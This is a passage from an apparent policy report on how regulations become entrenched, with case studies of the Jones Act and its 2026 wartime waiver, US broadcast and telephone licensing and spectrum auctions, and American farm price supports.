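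By one estimate, East Coast gasoline would have cost 63 cents a barrel less without the act, or about 1.5 cents a gallon. Jet fuel and diesel would have been about 2 cents a gallon cheaper. American consumers would have gained $769 million a year and fuel producers would have lost $367 million, for a net gain of about $400 million. The estimate excludes Puerto Rico, the West Coast and any profits that shipowners and shipyards would lose.

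Kellogg and Sweeney cite estimates of the Jones Act's cost to the whole economy that range from about $0.7 billion to $19 billion a year. The range is wide because the cost depends on how readily buyers would switch between domestic and foreign goods, which economists largely have to assume. Some places clearly pay more than others. Olney reports that sending a container from the East Coast to Puerto Rico on a Jones Act ship cost about $3,000, twice as much as sending one to the neighbouring Dominican Republic on a foreign ship.

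The effect on fuel prices costs most people a few dollars a year, the kind of small, scattered loss that Olson expected nobody to organise against. Oil companies have more at stake, but Kellogg and Sweeney found that those already supplying the East Coast benefit from its higher prices. They suggest this may be why both of Louisiana's senators have opposed repeal, although their state produces and refines so much oil.

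### Has the reason lapsed?

The best argument for the Jones Act is that cheap foreign shipping may not be available in a war. A country cannot train experienced sailors or reopen shipyards in a few weeks, so it has to keep some of both at work in peacetime. Carpenter (2026), the head of the American Waterways Operators, makes this case in *America's Maritime Future is Worth More Than a Penny at the Pump* and adds that the country does not let foreign operators run its domestic trucking, railways or air travel either. The comparison is fair for ownership and crews but weaker for construction, since Olney notes that no similar law makes American carriers buy American planes, trucks or trains.

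This rationale has clearly not disappeared, but it is harder to say whether the act still serves it. The Congressional Research Service found that much of the fleet was fairly old, that it lacked some commercially useful types of ship, and that the designs useful to merchants had moved away from those the military needs for carrying troops and equipment. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, wrote in 2025 that American yards had built five large commercial vessels in 2022, against nearly 1,800 in China. Critics take such numbers as proof that the law has failed, but a defender can answer that American yards might have built none without it, and no available study rules that out.

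The four conditions do not serve the security purpose equally well. If the government mainly wants ships and sailors, the building requirement may work against it by making ships so expensive that companies buy fewer of them. By Olney's figures, the number of Jones Act ships fell by 53 percent between 1997 and 2016, while the number of US-flagged ships that did not qualify for the domestic trade, and so could come from foreign yards, fell by only 14 percent. The two groups work in different trades, so the comparison is only suggestive. The Mercatus Center describes growing support for a reform that would drop only the building requirement. But if the purpose is to keep the yards open, that requirement is the most important part of the law.

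The other serious argument is that people have already spent money in reliance on the law. EPRINC's *Jones Act Waiver* (2026), a critical presentation, puts the price of an American-built tanker at 240 million dollars, against 51 million abroad. If Congress dropped the building requirement the day after a company took delivery, a rival could buy an equivalent ship for 189 million dollars less. Kellogg and Sweeney count 57 Jones Act tankers, so the owners could lose as much as 10.8 billion dollars in total if every tanker were new. The true figure is much lower because many are old.

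The extra 189 million dollars went mostly into steel and wages at an expensive yard and, unlike the price of a taxi permit, gave no earlier owner a windfall. This stake is closer to the case Coate and Morris describe, where a firm that has paid to adapt to a policy will fight harder to keep it.

### The suspension of 2026

The United States and Israel began military operations against Iran on 28 February 2026. The war effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passes, and American fuel prices rose sharply. On 17 March the Department of Homeland Security waived the Jones Act for 60 days at the request of the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense.

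Congress did not have to vote on the suspension because in 1950 it had directed agencies to waive shipping laws if the defence secretary thought it necessary for national defence. The current U.S. Code also requires the waiver to address "an immediate adverse effect on military operations". Pribyl, Kaasik and colleagues (2026) explain in *Jones Act Waiver Issued in Response to Iran Conflict* that the secretary must also tell four congressional committees within 24 hours why the waiver is necessary and confirm that too few American ships are available.

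The administration then extended the waiver three times.

| Period | Products covered | How a shipper used it |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March to 17 May | At least 659 | Told customs about the voyage |
| 18 May to 16 August | More than 600 | Told customs about the voyage |
| 17 August to 15 November | 237 | Asked permission for each voyage |
| 16 November to 14 February 2027 | No change | Asked permission for each voyage |

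The lawyers Pribyl, Tenev and colleagues (2026) describe the August procedure in *DHS Extends Jones Act Waiver Again and Adds Substantial Procedural Requirements*. A shipper who wants to use a foreign vessel sends the details to the Maritime Administration, the agency that supports American shipping, and explains how the voyage serves national defence. The agency asks American shipowners whether they can do the job, and they normally have 24 hours to reply. The Department of War then decides. The lawyers think pressure from the industry and its supporters in Congress probably led to the new restrictions.

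By mid-November, foreign ships had made 338 voyages under the waiver, according to *Trump To Extend Shipping Waiver For Oil, Fertilizer For 90 Days* (Dlouhy, 2026). The ships carried Texas crude to Pennsylvania and propane to Puerto Rico, and California received the most. Earlier presidents had lifted the rules only for single voyages or short periods, usually after hurricanes. Dlouhy calls this the longest and broadest waiver in more than seventy years.

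Most of the voyages came before the August restrictions. MarineLink's *White House to Extend Jones Act Shipping Waiver* (2026) reports about 300 uses of the earlier waivers and about 48 under the August terms. That is a fall from roughly two a day to one every two days. Murray (2026), in *White House Extends Jones Act Waiver*, puts the decline at 73 percent.

The two sides interpret the drop differently. The American Maritime Partnership had said all along that foreign ships were taking work from American ones. Its data, reported by Argus Media, showed that an American vessel was available for 49 of the first 59 voyages. On that view, the voyages that the August review stopped were unnecessary. The Cato Institute, which opposes the act, saw the early voyages as trade that the American fleet could not serve. The drop fits both accounts, because the government also removed hundreds of products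 from the list and made shippers wait for an answer. There is little to dispute about propane. The Maritime Executive's *Trump Administration Extends Jones Act Waiver for Another 90 Days* notes that the Jones Act fleet has no gas carriers, so foreign ships carrying propane had no American competitor to displace.

### Prices and investment

The waiver had little effect on fuel prices. The war raised the average price of gasoline from $2.98 a gallon to $3.91 in mid-November, so the increase does not measure the waiver's effect. Some analysts told Reuters that the waiver would probably cut gasoline prices by pennies a gallon at most. The Navy League's Center for Maritime Strategy, cited by MarineLink, calculated a much smaller effect of $0.000157 a gallon, using data from the first weeks, when there had been few voyages.

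Kellogg and Sweeney's estimate of 1.5 cents is a reasonable guide for a normal year, but 2026 was not a normal year. They point out that the price gap between the coasts rose above 15 dollars a barrel in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, compared with 2 or 3 dollars in the years they studied. They also expected little gasoline to move from the Gulf to California in the short run because of the state's special fuel rules. Yet California became the main destination for shipments under the waiver, and EPRINC found that the West Coast received as much jet fuel in 99 days as Jones Act ships had brought in 29 years. Estimates based on ordinary years may therefore miss some of what the law prevents in a crisis. It is less clear who kept the gains, though The Maritime Executive reports that many economic analysts think most of the money went to refiners and traders.

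The industry says the waiver has already damaged investment. The Shipbuilders Council of America reported that a maritime investment platform had halted plans to raise $1 billion, and it projected that another $6 billion of spending on ships over five years could be at risk. Both figures come from a trade association in the middle of a lobbying campaign, but the claim is plausible because nobody would pay $240 million for a tanker without expecting the law to last for most of the ship's life.

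### The campaign over its future

At the start of July, 52 House Republicans, including Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise, asked President Trump to let the waiver expire in August. In their letter, they called the act the "strongest shield against foreign exploitation of American waterways". The American Maritime Partnership ran advertisements, and more than a dozen social media influencers posted in support of the law.

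On the other side, Americans for Prosperity, a group backed by the Koch network, spent over $100,000 on digital advertisements for full repeal. Sheehan (2026) reports in *Citizen Outreach Backs Trump's Jones Act Waiver Extension* that more than two dozen free-market groups thanked the administration for the August extension. The American Petroleum Institute, the main oil lobby, asked for a narrower change, with exemptions that would start automatically when fuel ran short or prices jumped. This is close to what Kellogg and Sweeney's results would predict, since some oil companies would lose from permanent repeal but all of them might like more ships in an emergency.

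The waiver gave these companies something to defend, because shippers now had routes from the Gulf to California that they had rarely used before. Mike McKenna, a Republican energy lobbyist, told Bloomberg that "once you see something like this you can't unsee it". But the new users are a weaker interest than the old ones, because a trader who hires a foreign tanker for one voyage has invested almost nothing in the arrangement and can send the next cargo elsewhere. This would change if companies built terminals or signed long contracts that depended on the waiver.

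Repeated waivers might also weaken the law by leaving it with fewer future defenders. If investors stop ordering ships, fewer owners will have an expensive ship to protect in twenty years. Aaron Smith, the head of the Offshore Marine Service Association, seems to have a similar fear. "Every exception gets sold as temporary," he said (Schuler 2026, *Jones Act Waiver Extended Another 90 Days*).

Congress has kept the statute throughout. Since 1938 it has also granted exceptions of its own, often ones that help some shippers without threatening the American shipowners most likely to oppose them. The first let Canadian vessels carry passengers between two New York ports on Lake Ontario until an American operator offered to do it. Another, for Canadian ships carrying iron ore on the Great Lakes, was supposed to last only for the 1941 season, but Congress kept renewing it until 1952. The August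 procedure likewise lets a foreign ship in only after American owners have had the chance to take the job.

### Did the defenders keep the law alive?

The Jones Act easily meets the second part of this report's test, since yards, shipowners and crews would all lose income if the law ended. It only partly meets the first, because the security rationale still applies, although the building requirement may no longer serve it well. The waiver does not settle whether the requirement still works. The White House said the waiver was needed to keep military bases supplied with fuel, which would mean that a law meant to provide enough ships in a war had failed to do so. Carpenter argues that the real purpose was to lower gasoline prices before an election, in which case the waiver is poor evidence about the fleet's military value.

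The evidence on the third part, whether the defenders' actions mattered, is better than usual. In 2017, when reporters asked why the government had not waived the act for Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria, Trump said that many people in the shipping industry did not want it lifted. He waived it the next day. Later in the same term he considered relaxing the law for shipments of natural gas but dropped the plan under pressure from leading Republicans, although a former adviser wrote that he "hates the Jones Act". In August 2026 the administration narrowed the waiver after the industry protested, but in November it extended the waiver over the industry's objections. The defenders could change an executive's decisions at some times but not others, apparently depending on whether fuel prices were high.

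Congress might have kept the act even if the industry had been weaker. Senator John McCain proposed repeal in 2015 and failed, but many legislators may sincerely believe the security argument, and others may see no reason to spend time on a law that costs each voter a few dollars. The industry's lobbying, those beliefs and the general difficulty of passing bills were all present in the same years, so the history of a single law is not enough to separate their effects.

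## Radio and telephone licensing: from interference to protected markets

The Jones Act protected an established trade, whereas American broadcast licensing began when the industry was only a few years old. Regulators later had to decide how to treat FM radio, cable television and mobile phones as each appeared. Comparing those decisions helps show when licence holders could keep rivals out.

### Why radio needed rules

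When two stations in the same area transmit on the same frequency, they interfere, and listeners may hear neither clearly. Stations can avoid this by using different frequencies or broadcasting at different hours, but only if somebody can stop newcomers from ignoring the arrangement.

A 1912 law, written with radio telegraphs in mind, required radio operators to get a licence from the secretary of commerce. As the Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts* explains, a court ruled in 1923 that the secretary, Herbert Hoover, had to license anyone who met the law's requirements. Hoover kept assigning frequencies and delaying new applications until April 1926, when another court held that the law gave him no such discretion. The acting attorney general agreed in July. By December about 75 new stations had gone on the air and a similar number had changed frequency, according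 to a magazine report quoted in the economist Thomas Hazlett's *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (1990).

The Radio Act of February 1927 created a commission that could license a station for up to three years and set its frequency, power and hours. The commission had to consider whether a licence would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Licences were free, and the holder could not claim to own the frequency. In 1934 Congress re-enacted these provisions and gave the work to the new Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

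### Could a market have done the job?

In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase argued that Congress had misunderstood the problem. Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, quote his comparison with land. Nobody can grow wheat and park cars on the same field, but the government does not hold hearings to choose between the two uses; it lets somebody own the field and sell it. Coase thought the same system would work for radio, with the government defining exclusive rights to frequencies, auctioning them, and leaving the owners to trade.

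Hazlett accepts Coase's economics but thinks his history is wrong, because people in the 1920s already knew that frequencies could be property. They were buying and selling stations with the frequency included. In 1926 AT&T sold the New York station WEAF for $1 million, of which $800,000 was for its channel. That November an Illinois judge ruled for the *Chicago Tribune*'s station against a newcomer on a nearby frequency, because the *Tribune* had used its frequency first and spent money building an audience. Congress responded within weeks with a resolution requiring stations to sign away any claim to own their frequencies.

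In Hazlett's account, the Radio Act was a bargain in which politicians gained influence over broadcasting and established stations gained protection from newcomers. The best evidence is what the stations asked for at a 1925 conference, when interference was not yet a serious problem. They endorsed a public-interest test that would give "due consideration" to existing stations, and voted down a proposal to extend the broadcast band by about half. In April 1927 the new commission also refused to widen the band, saying this would inconvenience listeners, who would need new sets. Hazlett replies that anyone who didn't want a new set could have kept the old one and heard the same stations.

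The free licences became very valuable. Hazlett reports an estimate that 492 television stations on the better channels earned $847 million a year in rents in 1975, measured in 1985 dollars. If we value the licences as we did the invented permit, using a 5 percent discount rate, they were worth about $17 billion, or $34 million a station. Many owners had bought their stations from someone else, at prices that included the value of these rents.

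But the broadcasters did not get everything they wanted. After the Illinois ruling, many pressed for outright ownership, which Hoover opposed, so licensing may have been their second choice.

Moss and Fein think Hazlett dismisses the public reasons for the law too quickly. Members of Congress repeatedly said they feared a few companies would control a powerful political medium. Representative Luther Johnson pointed out that if a trust bought every newspaper, somebody could start another, but nobody could start another radio station once the frequencies were full. A market in frequencies would not solve that problem. A market in votes would similarly end any shortage of votes, but it would not be good for democracy. Moss and Fein also note that the act banned foreign owners, a rule established stations had little reason to want because it reduced the number of people who could buy their stations.

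It is also doubtful that the courts were controlling interference. The Illinois decision was a temporary order from one trial judge, and interference continued. Hazlett answers, in a later book quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Hazlett’s Political Spectrum*, that the chaos lasted less than eight months and that Hoover "created a problem in order to solve it" by not defending his powers. Even if that is right, private ownership might have had other drawbacks. Jackson (2023) concludes in *Dispelling Revisionist Myths Regarding Spectrum Property Rights in the 1920s* that it would have brought more radio to cities but much less to rural areas.

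The law did little to prevent concentration. By the end of 1938, stations belonging to the national networks used 97 percent of the country's night-time broadcasting power, according to the Federal Judicial Center. The FCC later restricted the networks' contracts with stations over the objections of NBC and CBS, and the Supreme Court upheld the restrictions in 1943, so the regulator was not simply working for the incumbents. I think Congress probably had mixed motives and neither side's account is complete. What happened to new technologies is more useful evidence of entrenchment.

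### New technologies and old licence holders

FM radio is the best-known story of suppression, but the evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests. In 1933 Edwin Armstrong patented a system that removed most of the static from radio. He believed that RCA, which owned the NBC network, worked against FM to protect its investment in AM radio and television. In May 1936 the FCC gave FM only four channels. At an FCC hearing the next month, an RCA official who had recently been the FCC's chief engineer discussed the higher frequencies without mentioning RCA's own FM tests. The FCC raised the number of channels to forty in 1940, and commercial service began in January 1941.

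In June 1945 the FCC moved FM to higher frequencies, which made about 500,000 radio sets obsolete. Its stated reason was that signals in the old band would bounce off the upper atmosphere and interfere with distant stations. *Rainbow in the Sky* (Slotten, 1996) shows that the engineering was uncertain. An industry panel had voted 17 to 3 to leave FM where it was, and the FCC's main expert witness admitted an error in his calculations but stood by his conclusion.

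But RCA and NBC opposed the move, as Time's *More Air for FM* also reported in 1945. CBS supported it, which Slotten attributes mainly to a dispute over television, because CBS wanted to push the whole television industry to higher frequencies that suited its colour system. Several manufacturers that had not yet invested much in FM also supported the change. Armstrong thought the move set FM back more than two years. The 1945 decision can explain only part of why FM's audience did not overtake AM's until after 1979.

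Cable television fits the theory better. It began in the late 1940s to bring television to towns with poor reception. When cable companies started importing programmes from distant cities, local stations objected that they would lose viewers and that free local television would suffer. In 1966 the FCC barred cable systems in the hundred largest markets from importing distant stations unless they first justified it at a hearing. It relaxed this rule in 1972 but kept some limits on distant stations until 1980. Broadcasters and cinema owners also warned that pay channels would buy up films and sport, and the FCC restricted what those channels could show until a court struck down the rules in 1977.

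In 1947 engineers at AT&T's Bell Labs proposed dividing a city into small cells so that many mobile phone callers could reuse the same frequencies, but the FCC did not begin a full inquiry until 1968. Television broadcasters objected to giving up channels 70 to 83, although few stations used them. Motorola, which dominated two-way radio, and smaller radio companies objected to letting AT&T run the new service alone. The FCC eventually chose to issue two licences in each city, with one reserved for a local telephone company, and commercial service began in Chicago in October 1983. The equipment for passing a moving caller between cells was impractical for much of the time between 1947 and 1983, so the 15 years after 1968 are a fairer measure of the regulatory delay, some of which came from companies trying to enter the market.

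### The telephone monopoly

AT&T's position rested on a separate bargain. In 1913, under threat of an antitrust case, the company promised to connect independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines and to stop buying competitors without approval. Regulators later accepted a single telephone company in each area, controlled its prices, and expected it to provide affordable service almost everywhere.

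AT&T also barred customers from attaching equipment that it had not supplied. It argued, reasonably, that a faulty device could damage the network or injure a repair worker. But the ban also guaranteed sales for AT&T's own manufacturer, Western Electric, and AT&T applied it to devices that posed no such danger. One was the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep others in the room from overhearing. The FCC sided with AT&T in 1955, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision the next year.

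The Carterfone connected telephone callers to people on two-way radios. The user placed an ordinary handset in a cradle, so the device had no electrical connection to the network. In 1968 the FCC ruled that AT&T could not ban equipment that did no harm. AT&T then required customers to rent a protective device from the telephone company before connecting their own equipment directly. The FCC replaced this requirement with technical standards that dealt with the original safety concern and that any manufacturer could meet, but lawsuits delayed the full scheme until 1977.

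The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974, alleging that it used its control of local lines to hold back competitors in long-distance service and equipment. Two years later the company backed a bill to protect its monopoly, but the bill never passed, although it attracted many sponsors in Congress. AT&T settled the lawsuit in 1982, and on 1 January 1984 it gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven regional firms. This history fits Crandall's observation that courts and agencies loosened telephone rules while Congress protected broadcasters. AT&T's allies in Congress could not easily stop a lawsuit already before a judge.

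### The Telecommunications Act of 1996

Congress made the next big change in 1996. Until then, telephone service, broadcasting and cable each had their own rules, as Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) explains. Digital technology was making these divisions obsolete by letting any network carry calls or video. The 1996 act allowed companies to enter each other's markets and required local telephone companies to share parts of their networks with rivals. The FCC carried it out through more than 100 rulemakings and other actions.

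Parts of the act soon became outdated. It set detailed conditions that the regional telephone companies had to meet before selling long-distance service, but within a decade long distance had largely stopped being a separate business. Two of those companies had bought the largest long-distance carriers, including AT&T. Brookings concludes that the tendency towards large firms was stronger than the law's attempt to promote competition.

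The act also fixed a distinction between a "telecommunications service", which carries a customer's messages unchanged, and an "information service", which stores or processes information. Providers of the first must serve the public on fair terms, while providers of the second have far fewer duties. Apart from Section 230, which shields websites from liability for their users' posts, the act contained little about the internet, and broadband could plausibly fall into either category. The FCC treated cable broadband as an information service in 2002, moved broadband to the stricter category in 2015, moved it back in 2017 and returned it to the stricter category in 2024. A few months after the Supreme Court decided that judges should no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear laws, a federal appeals court ruled in January 2025 that broadband was an information service.

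For two decades, the act's vague wording in effect delegated power to the FCC, until the courts took much of that power away. The act also explicitly allowed the FCC to stop applying many telecommunications rules when they were no longer necessary, a power called forbearance. Courts are less likely to take this power away, but it only lets the agency remove duties. Extending the stricter rules to a service that falls outside them requires a new law.

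Brookings and AEI draw different lessons from this history for AI. Brookings wants an expert agency to police how dominant companies behave, since lawmakers cannot predict the technology. AEI's *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025) argues that Europe discouraged investment by applying telephone-era sharing rules to broadband, and warns against regulating new AI systems as if they were older ones. Both would avoid writing today's technical categories into law, but Brookings would still require powerful firms to give competitors access.

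### Selling licences and buying them back

For decades, applicants for the same licence competed at hearings over who would best serve the public. In the 1980s the FCC began awarding mobile phone licences by lottery, which was faster but still gave winners a windfall. One group won the licence for Cape Cod in 1989 and soon sold it for about $41 million. Congress authorised auctions in 1993, when it wanted to reduce the deficit, and the first took place in July 1994. In *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*, Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2009) estimate that auctions had prevented roughly $17 billion in economic losses in the United States.

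Congress at first exempted broadcasters from auctions. The 1996 act even favoured existing television stations for new digital licences, and they received a second channel free while they switched over. Auctioning mobile licences was politically easier because nobody yet held them. Auctions give the windfall to the public, but they do not prevent entrenchment. The winner has paid full price and so has as much to lose from a later change as Tullock's second permit holder.

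By 2012 mobile companies wanted more spectrum, and television stations held frequencies that were worth more for phones. Congress authorised an "incentive auction", which the FCC ran from March 2016 to March 2017. It worked as follows:

1. The FCC chose how much of the television band to clear.
2. It offered each participating station a high price to go off the air, or a lower one to move to a less desirable band. The offers fell in each round, and a station could refuse and keep broadcasting.
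3. After each refusal, software checked which other stations could still fit into the remaining channels. When a station no longer fitted, its price stopped falling, and that was what the FCC would pay it.
4. Mobile companies then bid against each other for the cleared frequencies.
5. If their bids did not cover the payments to stations and other costs, the FCC reduced the amount to clear and repeated the process.

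It took four attempts.

| Spectrum to clear | Price of clearing stations | Mobile companies' bids |
|---|---|---|
| 126 MHz | $86.4 billion | $23.1 billion |
| 114 MHz | $54.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
| 108 MHz | $40.3 billion | $19.7 billion |
| 84 MHz | $10.1 billion | $19.8 billion |

The final payments went to 175 stations and averaged about $57 million each. More than $7 billion went to reducing the deficit, and $1.75 billion was set aside to help other stations move.

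This was close to the buyout that Tullock recommended, and the bidding largely solved his problem of who should pay and how much. It also confirmed his worry about expectations, because investment firms had bought stations beforehand, hoping to sell their frequencies. The Radio Act helped unexpectedly, because stations did not own their frequencies and the FCC could therefore move nearly a thousand of them to new channels without their consent. If Congress had accepted private ownership in 1927, any of those stations might have held out for more money.

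The FCC used payments again in 2020, when it offered satellite companies up to $9.7 billion to leave part of the "C-band" early. The auction of those frequencies raised $81 billion. The FCC's general authority to hold auctions expired in March 2023 because Congress failed to renew it. In July 2025 Congress restored the authority until 2034 and ordered the FCC to auction at least another 100 MHz of the C-band within two years. That November the FCC proposed to auction up to 180 MHz. It also scheduled a June 2026 auction of mobile licences left over from an earlier sale.

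The FCC can also threaten to take a licence back. In May 2025 it began reviewing whether EchoStar, a satellite and mobile company, was making enough use of its spectrum. By September EchoStar had agreed to sell licences to AT&T for about $23 billion and to SpaceX for about $17 billion. The pressure moved the frequencies to companies that wanted to use them, but EchoStar, as the existing holder, collected the money.

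## Farm support: emergency measures that became permanent

American farm support has mostly reached farmers as cash or higher crop prices, whereas the broadcasters' rents came from limits on who could transmit. It began during a disaster in which farmers' net income fell by about two-thirds between 1929 and 1932. *The Agricultural Adjustment Act* (1933) opens by declaring an "acute economic emergency" caused partly by the gap between farm prices and the prices of other goods. That December, *Economic Bases for the Agricultural Adjustment Act*, by the government economists Ezekiel and Bean (1933), set out the official evidence for the emergency.

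The act paid farmers to plant less and taxed food processors to cover the cost. Under section 13, the farm programme was to end when the president proclaimed that the emergency in agriculture was over, which no president ever did. The Supreme Court struck down the tax and the production contracts in January 1936, but Congress passed a substitute within two months and a fuller law in 1938.

### How the early programmes worked

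The main price support was a loan that the farmer did not have to repay in cash. Suppose the government sets a loan rate of $7.45 a bushel for corn and the market price is $4.24. A farmer who pledges 1,000 bushels borrows $7,450. If the price stays at $4.24, the farmer can keep the money and hand over the corn, which is worth only $4,240.

A high guaranteed price encourages farmers to grow more than buyers want, so the government also tried to limit production. An acreage allotment gave each farm a share of the land that officials thought the country needed for a crop, based on what the farm had planted before. Farmers could partly get around this by idling their worst fields and using more fertiliser on the rest. A marketing quota limited what a farm could sell and penalised any excess. Two-thirds of the growers had to approve it in a vote. Both limits favoured people who were already farming.

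In the early 1930s about one American in four lived on a farm, and farm people earned much less than everyone else. Fewer than one in fifty live on a farm now. The number of farms fell from 6.8 million in 1935 to 1.9 million in 2022. In 2023 the median farm household had an income of about $98,000, against about $81,000 for all households, although the typical farm household lost a little money on farming and lived on other earnings. Farm support can therefore no longer be justified as relief for a poor quarter of the population. Olson's theory suggests that the programmes survived the fall in the number of farmers because each remaining farmer has more at stake if total spending stays the same.

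### A default that almost nobody wants

Congress now sets most farm policy through a "farm bill", a law that it renews about every five years. As the Congressional Research Service's *Expiration of the 2018 Farm Bill and Extension for 2025* (2024) explains, parts of the 1938 law and a 1949 law have no expiry date. Each farm bill only suspends these provisions, which are known in Washington as "permanent law". If a farm bill expires and Congress lets the suspension lapse, the old price supports return.

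The old formulas are based on parity, the relationship between the prices farmers received and the prices they paid in 1910–1914. If the things farmers buy cost twenty times as much as they did then, the parity price of wheat is twenty times its price then, even though a farmer can now grow far more wheat with the same labour. The government would have to support each crop at some percentage of parity. Even at the lowest percentages the Congressional Research Service used, support prices would have been well above market prices in 2024.

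| Product | Support price under permanent law | Market price, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Milk, per 100 pounds | $49.43 | $22.80 |
| Wheat, per bushel | $15.08 | $5.52 |
| Corn, per bushel | $7.45 | $4.24 |
| Rice, per 100 pounds | $24.50 | $16.80 |
| Cotton, per pound | $1.59 | $0.84 |

Milk would be affected first, because its new "crop year" begins on 1 January. To raise the price to $49.43 per hundredweight, the government might have to buy about 15 percent of the country's milk, or 339 million hundredweight, for about $17 billion a year. The existing dairy programme was expected to cost $384 million in 2024. The $17 billion is a rough figure based on a 1985 estimate of how buyers respond to prices, but the gap between the two costs is too large for this to matter much. Shoppers would also pay far more for milk.

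This makes it very hard to end farm support by letting a farm bill expire. A member of Congress can end an ordinary programme with an expiry date by blocking its renewal. Blocking a farm bill brings back much more expensive supports, so even opponents of subsidies have a reason to vote for renewal. Farmers also have reasons to want a new bill, because permanent law doesn't support soybeans, peanuts or sugar, and dairy farmers might lose customers if milk prices doubled.

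To remove the threat, Congress would have to repeal the old laws, and it has come close. Both houses passed a repeal in 1995 as part of a budget package, which President Clinton vetoed for other reasons. The House voted for repeal again in 1996, but the Senate preferred another suspension, which became law. In 2013 the House voted to replace the 1938 and 1949 laws with its new crop programme, which would have had no expiry date. That would have removed the threat of absurd milk prices, but also the main reason for Congress to review the new programme.

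Permanent law therefore works a bit like a review clause, because it makes Congress revisit farm policy regularly. But when legislators are short of time, the easiest way to avoid the old prices is to extend the current bill, as they did in 2023 and again in 2024. The old prices also don't necessarily return as soon as an extension ends. One ran out at the end of 2013, and Congress did not finish the next farm bill until February 2014. The Department of Agriculture did not start buying milk in those weeks, and it would probably have needed time to write new regulations first.

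### Who keeps the subsidy

If Tullock is right about capitalisation, farmland owners should end up with most of the money. Tenants competing for subsidised fields should bid up the rent until the subsidy has passed to the landlord. More than half of American cropland is rented, so economists can test this.

*The Incidence of U.S. Agricultural Subsidies on Farmland Rental Rates* (Kirwan 2009) used changes in farm policy to separate the effect of subsidies on rents from the effect of land quality, since better land attracts both higher rents and larger payments. Tenants kept about 75 percent of the subsidy and landlords got 25 percent. Landlords got more where the rental market was more competitive, which suggests that many tenants keep part of the payment because too few others bid for the land.

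*Who benefits from agricultural subsidies*, a later study that used records for individual soybean and rice fields, similarly found that landlords took less than a quarter of an extra subsidy dollar. The published version put their share at 20 to 28 cents. When the researchers used whole-farm averages instead, the landlords' share on the same farms appeared to be 42 to 49 cents, so imprecise data may explain some of the higher estimates in earlier work. But Hendricks, Janzen and Dhuyvetter point out that many leases fix the rent for several years. A study of rents soon after a subsidy changes could therefore miss part of what landlords eventually collect.

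Suppose an acre brings in $40 a year in subsidies and investors use a 5 percent discount rate. The subsidy adds $800 to the acre's value if the landlord can collect all of it, but only $200 if the landlord gets a quarter. These estimates weaken the claim that buyers have already paid for nearly all the future benefits, at least on rented land. But the subsidy is no weaker politically, because a tenant who keeps three-quarters of the money has a good reason to defend it without owning land.

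### The attempt to end the payments

In 1996, when crop prices were high and Republicans had recently won control of Congress, lawmakers tried to move farmers away from price-linked support. Their bill, which supporters called "Freedom to Farm", let farmers plant almost whatever they wanted. It replaced payments that rose when prices fell with fixed payments to farmers already in the programmes. These would total about $36 billion over seven years, with annual payments falling to about $4 billion in 2002. Many people saw this as a way to phase out support, but the law did not specify what would happen after 2002, and permanent farm law stayed on the books.

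Farmers received the fixed payments in 1996 and 1997 even though prices were good. Then exports weakened during the Asian financial crisis and crop prices fell. Congress added about $6 billion of emergency aid in October 1998 and nearly $9 billion in 1999, with more in each of the next two years. Total direct payments rose from about $7 billion in 1996 to about $23 billion in 2000. The 2002 farm bill turned the emergency aid into a regular programme that paid farmers when prices fell below a target. It also kept the fixed payments but ended their scheduled decline.

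The 1996 law resembled a buyout, except that the government paid farmers without ending the programme. Farmers still had their land, their organisations and their friends on the agriculture committees, and Congress could not prevent a later Congress from helping them. Bad luck also mattered, since ending support might have been easier if prices had stayed high until 2002. But a reform that survives only while crop prices are high is unlikely to last, because crop prices always fall eventually.

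Congress ended the fixed payments in 2014, after several years of high crop prices had made them hard to justify, and replaced them with today's two main programmes. Price Loss Coverage pays when a crop's price falls below a "reference price" that Congress sets, and Agriculture Risk Coverage pays when revenue falls below a recent average.

### Wool and mohair

The wool and mohair programme is a much clearer example of a rule that outlived its purpose. In 1954 Congress decided the country needed more domestic wool for military uniforms and began paying sheep farmers a bonus on the wool they sold. The programme also covered mohair, the hair of Angora goats, most of which came from Texas. The bonus was a percentage of the sale price, so the farmers who got the best prices also got the largest payments.

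Synthetic fibres soon made wool less important to the army. By 1960 wool was off the government's list of strategic materials, but the payments continued for more than thirty years after that. In 1993, when the deficit was a major political issue and the programme was widely mocked, Congress voted to phase it out by the end of 1995.

Mohair producers began getting help again in the emergency packages that followed the 1998 fall in crop prices, and the 2002 farm bill restored regular price support for wool and mohair. Nobody seriously argued that the army needed mohair. Both the chairman of the House Agriculture Committee and its senior Democrat represented districts in west Texas, which may have helped, although a small item in a very large bill can also pass because few people notice it. Mohair meets the first part of the test for entrenchment better than the Jones Act or the Arkansas crew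 law does. It also shows that a programme may return after Congress ends it if its former beneficiaries are still in business and a suitable bill comes along.

### The aid of 2025 and 2026

The budget law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025 increased spending on farm programmes by an estimated $66 billion over ten years, according to Tidgren's *Reviewing the Agricultural Provisions in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. The American Farm Bureau Federation, the lobby whose growth Olson traced to government help, reports that the law raised reference prices for major crops by 10 to 21 percent and extended the main programmes through 2031. From 2031, reference prices will also rise by 0.5 percent a year.

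The same law made large cuts to food assistance for poor households. Congress had included food assistance in the farm bill since 1973, which gave members from cities a reason to vote for crop subsidies. In 2025 Republicans used a budget procedure that needed only a simple majority in the Senate, so they could raise farm support without those city members' votes. The alliance evidently helped sustain the subsidies, but farm groups did not need it in 2025.

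One-off aid has grown even faster. In December 2024 Congress approved about $10 billion for farmers' economic losses and nearly $21 billion for disasters. The American Farm Bureau Federation's *Farmer Bridge Assistance Program* describes the programme the administration announced a year later, with $11 billion for growers of row crops such as corn and soybeans. Johnson's *Trump seeks E15, hemp fix and $11B in farm aid in funding bill* reports that in June 2026 the administration asked for another $11.1 billion, as part of a package of nearly $90 billion related to the Iran war. By October lawmakers were trying to attach about the same amount to a defence bill, but Congress had not approved it.

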